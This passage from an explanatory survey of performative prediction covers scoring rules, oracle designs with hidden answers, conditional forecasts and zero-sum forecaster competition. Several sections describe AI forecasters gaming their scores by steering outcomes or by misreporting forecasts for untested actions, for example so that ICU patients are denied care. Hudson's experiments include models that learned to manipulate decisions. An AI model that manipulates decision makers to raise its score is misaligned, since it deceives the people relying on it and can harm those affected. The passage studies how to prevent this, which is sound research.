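provided that the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the forecaster reports 0.80 if there are no audits, 0.75 if κ = 1 and 0.71 if κ = 9.

She never quite reaches 0.7. Chan proves that no finite fine of this kind makes honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless p is 0, ½ or 1. The fine, like the penalty for inaccuracy, has zero slope at the honest report, so it can't offset the reward for influence there.

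Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule. The forecaster gets a fixed salary, minus a fine proportional to her error, so she does best to report p exactly. But the auditor can set that fine only if he can find out p, and if he could do that easily he would hardly need a forecaster. Subpoenaed documents might reveal what a financial institution really believed, but Chan does not see how to impose a comparable penalty on an algorithm.

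It is also unclear what the audit should enforce. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts pull the chance towards ½, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. If p is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the chance of victory falls to 0.644, so she passes the audit with a forecast that publication has made badly wrong.

### Several outcomes under the same forecast

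Boeken and colleagues propose to penalize the forecaster by D(r) alone. For the quadratic score with a single squared term, D(r) is the squared difference between her report and the probability of the event once she has made that report. The evaluator doesn't know that probability, but he can estimate the squared difference without bias if he observes at least two independent outcomes produced under the same forecast.

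Suppose a bank tells ten similar borrowers that each has a 0.9 chance of repaying, and seven of them repay. The observed frequency is 0.7, and its squared distance from the forecast is 0.04. Even a perfect forecast would usually miss the observed frequency by a little, so the evaluator subtracts an estimate of this sampling noise:

(0.7 − 0.9)² − (0.7 × 0.3)/(10 − 1) = 0.040 − 0.023 = 0.017.

With two borrowers, the formula charges (1 − r)² if both repay, r² if neither does, and −r(1 − r) if one does. When the chance that follows the forecast is p, the average charge is

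p²(1 − r)² + (1 − p)²r² − 2p(1 − p)r(1 − r) = [p(1 − r) − (1 − p)r]² = (p − r)².

This mirrors the two-draw correction for sampled forecasts, with a second outcome from the world in place of a second draw from the forecast.

In the example with α = 0.5, the average penalty is now about 0.01 for a report of 0.899 and zero for a report of 0.7. If the evaluator forgot to subtract the noise, the average penalty would be (p − r)² + p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of outcomes. The score would then still include 1/n of the old reward for making the event predictable.

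With the machine, p always equals r, so the average charge is (r − r)² = 0 for every report. This removes the bias towards certainty, but it also leaves the forecaster no reason to prefer one report to another, so an employer learns nothing from the one she picks. The three correct forecasts of the bank run also tie at zero, so the method no longer favours the extremes, but it does not help depositors.

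The main practical limitation is the need for repeated outcomes. A bank has many borrowers and a hospital has many patients, but an election happens only once. The outcomes must also be independent and all follow the same forecast. Boeken and colleagues give unbiased estimators for the quadratic score and the energy score. No fixed number of outcomes is enough for an unbiased estimator of the logarithmic score, because entropy, like the logarithm in Kimpara and colleagues' proof, is not a polynomial.

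### Adjusting the report while the outcome stays fixed

Another approach changes how the forecaster improves her report. She publishes r, sees outcomes that follow f(r), and then finds the report that would have scored best on those same outcomes, ignoring that a different report would have produced different outcomes. If the best report is r itself, r is performatively stable. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report for outcomes that follow f(r) is f(r), so the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f.

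Repeated retraining searches for such a report by setting each new forecast equal to the distribution that followed the last one. In the example with α = 0.5, a forecaster who starts at 1 moves to 0.85, 0.775 and 0.7375, halving her distance from 0.7 each time. In the bank run, her forecasts settle at 0.1 if she starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if she starts above it. They stay at 0.6 only if she starts there. With the machine, every report is stable, so she stays wherever she starts.

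Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as safer than choosing the report with the highest expected score, because nothing steers the choice of fixed point towards a goal. But a bank run caused by an unlucky starting point is as bad for depositors as one that a forecaster chose.

Repeated retraining may also never settle on one forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model forecasts 90%, these patients get extra care and 20% die. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 20%, so they don't get extra care and 90% die, and the cycle repeats. No forecast matches the death rate that follows it. A forecaster who maximises her expected score reports exactly 70%, the closest she can get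 to 90% without triggering extra care, so these patients die at the higher rate.

When a forecaster learns over many rounds, her regret is the amount by which the best alternative reports would have outscored her actual ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if regret is calculated with the outcomes held fixed, average regret vanishes in their setting if and only if average prediction error does. If the calculation instead includes how other reports would have changed the outcomes, low regret again leads to the forecasts with the highest expected score, even when they are inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prices in a prediction market end up close to fixed points when each trader has little weight, because no trader can then gain much by influencing the event.

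Ordinary training adjusts a model to data that already exist, so the outcomes are fixed. Hudson nevertheless lists several ways a model might come to exploit its influence on outcomes. It might choose forecasts by searching for a high expected score, or generalise badly from historical data to a setting where its forecasts affect what happens. Competition between models could also favour those whose forecasts happen to make events predictable, even if no training step rewards this directly.

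### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

Hiding the forecast is a more direct way to keep the outcome fixed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed this idea for an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets zero reward whatever the outcome.

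The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody has read its answer, so the answer can't affect the outcome it is scored on. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the state of the actual world to the oracle's reward.

For the intensive care unit, the oracle would report a 90% risk of death. Doctors would respond with extra care, and 20% of the patients would die. The forecast doesn't match the actual death rate, but it gives the doctors the information they need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts of this kind, which lead them to prevent the predicted harm. It also describes a version that erases answers only in the world model the system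 uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

The forecast is less useful when the reader wants to know what will happen after publication. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0 when the prediction was hidden from investors. When investors could read it, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. The network learned to predict the hidden-case profits perfectly, but if it published a prediction of 6, the company earned 7.8. The only correct public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. After the network had learned the hidden-case profits, its mean squared error on published forecasts stayed at about 19.

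The design also limits questions to those whose answers the automatic system can grade without human help. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If an answer is erased, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. Learning is slow because only hidden answers are scored. If 1% are hidden, 1,000 scored answers require 100,000 questions.

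### Forecasts for each possible action

Most forecasts affect events through what people do in response. The forecaster can therefore report a separate probability of the outcome for each possible response, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures for different levels of emissions. If the forecast affects the outcome only through these responses, the chance of the outcome given each response does not depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds.

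A conditional forecast can be correct in the social-distancing example, where no single forecast was. It predicts many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions remain true when officials impose distancing.

However, the decision maker will take only one of the actions, so the forecasts for the others go untested. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose a project has a 0.5 chance of success under plan A and a 0.25 chance under plan B, and the decision maker will adopt whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, he adopts A, and her expected quadratic score, the negative of the squared error in her forecast of success, is −0.25. If she instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, he adopts B, and her false forecast for A is never tested. Her expected score rises to about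 −0.19 because B's result is easier to predict.

Lying also earns a higher expected score under the logarithmic score, −0.562 compared with −0.693 for honesty. In the intensive care unit example, an honest forecast leads the doctors to give extra care, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.500. If she claims that patients would be even more likely to die with the care than without it, the doctors withhold it and her expected score rises to −0.325.

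Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result that applies when the evaluator does not restrict how reports lead to actions. Suppose the decision maker adopts plan B only if the forecast is at most 0.4 for A and at least 0.4 for B. The forecaster then does best to report 0.4 for both, which gives her a score of −0.21. Even her forecast for the adopted plan is now false. Choosing at random some of the time does not by itself remove the problem. If the decision maker tosses a coin to pick a plan one time in three and otherwise follows this rule, the forecaster still scores about −0.22 by lying and about −0.24 by being honest.

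Researchers have proposed three methods. The table shows each one applied to the original example, in which the decision maker prefers the plan with the higher forecast.

| Expected payment | Honest: 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B | False: 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score for the adopted plan | −0.250 | −0.188 |
| One point if the project succeeds | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Random choice, score divided by the plan's probability | −0.438 | −0.528 |
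| Quadratic score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.090 |

**Sharing the decision maker's goal.** In 2020, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed paying the forecaster in proportion to the decision maker's benefit, so that she wants him to choose the better plan. This is close to McCarthy's idea of selling the weatherman his client's business. The payment is proper but not strictly proper, because any report that ranks A above B earns 0.5. Boeken and colleagues add a small multiple of an ordinary strictly proper score. If that score ranges from 0 to 1 and its weight is below 0.25, which is the difference in benefit between the plans, she can't gain by causing the wrong choice, and she maximizes her expected payment only if she is also honest about the plan he adopts.

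Hudson objects that the decision maker must write down his preferences over all outcomes as a formula, which is often very hard. The method also fails if the outcome can change the decision maker's preferences or ability to report them.

**Choosing at random.** In 2011 Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision maker give every action a positive probability and divide the score by the probability of the action he takes. If φ(a) is the probability of action a, the forecaster's expected payment is

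Σ φ(a) × S(r_a, q_a)/φ(a) = Σ S(r_a, q_a),

where r_a and q_a are the reported and true distributions given a. The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing them, and every forecast counts equally. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, apply this to decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each action before the organiser chooses one. They let traders buy securities that pay 1/φ(a) if the organiser takes action a and the stated outcome follows. The traders don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

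The organiser must, however, carry out his threat. A hospital would have to withhold extra care from some patients who need it. If it did so for 1% of them, it would also have to multiply the scores for those cases by 100, so payments would vary widely. The rarer the bad actions, the more payments would vary and the more data a machine learning system would need. But Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster who learns from enough such data needs only one round of retraining, because she sees results for every action and those results don't depend on her previous forecasts.

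**Competition between forecasters.** Hudson's method needs at least two forecasters. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. With two forecasters and the logarithmic score, the first expects

[−H(q) − KL(q‖r₁)] − [−H(q) − KL(q‖r₂)] = KL(q‖r₂) − KL(q‖r₁),

where q is the distribution given the action taken. The entropy appears in both scores and cancels. The rival's score thus does the work that repeated outcomes did in the divergence method, and one outcome is enough.

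The decision maker also needs a suitable way to combine conflicting forecasts. In one version, he believes the most favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster reports 0.2 for plan A and her rival honestly reports 0.5, he still adopts A, and the liar loses 0.09 on average. If both report 0.2, he adopts B and they tie at zero. But either could then switch to 0.5 and get A adopted, which would gain her 0.09 and lose the other as much, so the shared lie is unstable. Exaggerating in favour of B also fails, because a forecaster who reports 0.6 for B gets it adopted and then loses to a rival who reported 0.25.

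Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be somewhat wrong, although a large error gives the rival a chance to score higher. The decision maker can get honest forecasts for several actions by choosing among them at random, and he can leave out any action he would never willingly take.

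Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions with high predicted benefit. Hudson designed the training to take account of the forecasting models' effect on these choices. With an ordinary logarithmic loss, the models became the most accurate of all about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped improving. With the zero-sum loss, accuracy and benefit both kept rising.

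In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training two slightly different versions of a model against each other removed this behaviour faster and more completely than ignoring the model's influence during training.

These experiments are small, and the theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasters with different private information might behave differently. Two forecasters who agreed to report the same false probabilities would neither gain nor lose by it, so the method relies on each wanting to beat the other.

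Conditional forecasts also depend on a sufficiently detailed list of actions. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still influence what the diner orders. Hudson shows that the decision maker can handle a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half to keep, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions.

### Another forecast in place of the outcome

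For some questions nobody will ever observe the outcome, or not soon enough to pay anyone. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each participant against a later participant's forecast instead. If the reference forecast is m, a report of r earns

Σ m(y) log r(y).

The market ends with some probability after each report, and all but a few participants are paid according to the final forecast.

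This works if the reference forecaster knows more than the participant being scored. Suppose a participant believes an event has a 0.7 chance, and expects the reference forecaster to learn something new and report either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average of these is 0.7, so if she reports r, her expected payment is 0.7 × log r + 0.3 × log(1 − r), the same as if she were scored on the event itself. This is highest when she reports 0.7.

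This method relies on assumptions about the reference forecaster instead of on the outcome. The reference forecaster must report honestly and have all the relevant information the earlier participant had, plus some of her own. Otherwise the participant might expect the reference forecast to differ from her own belief, and would report the forecast she expected instead.

The participant's report must also not mislead the reference forecaster whose forecast is used to score it. If she had no information of her own and copied the report, m would equal r, the payment would be −H(r), and the participant would do best to report certainty. If she moved halfway towards any exaggeration, the average reference forecast would be 0.7 + 0.5(r − 0.7), and the participant would report 0.899, the same as for an event that the participant could influence to the same degree.
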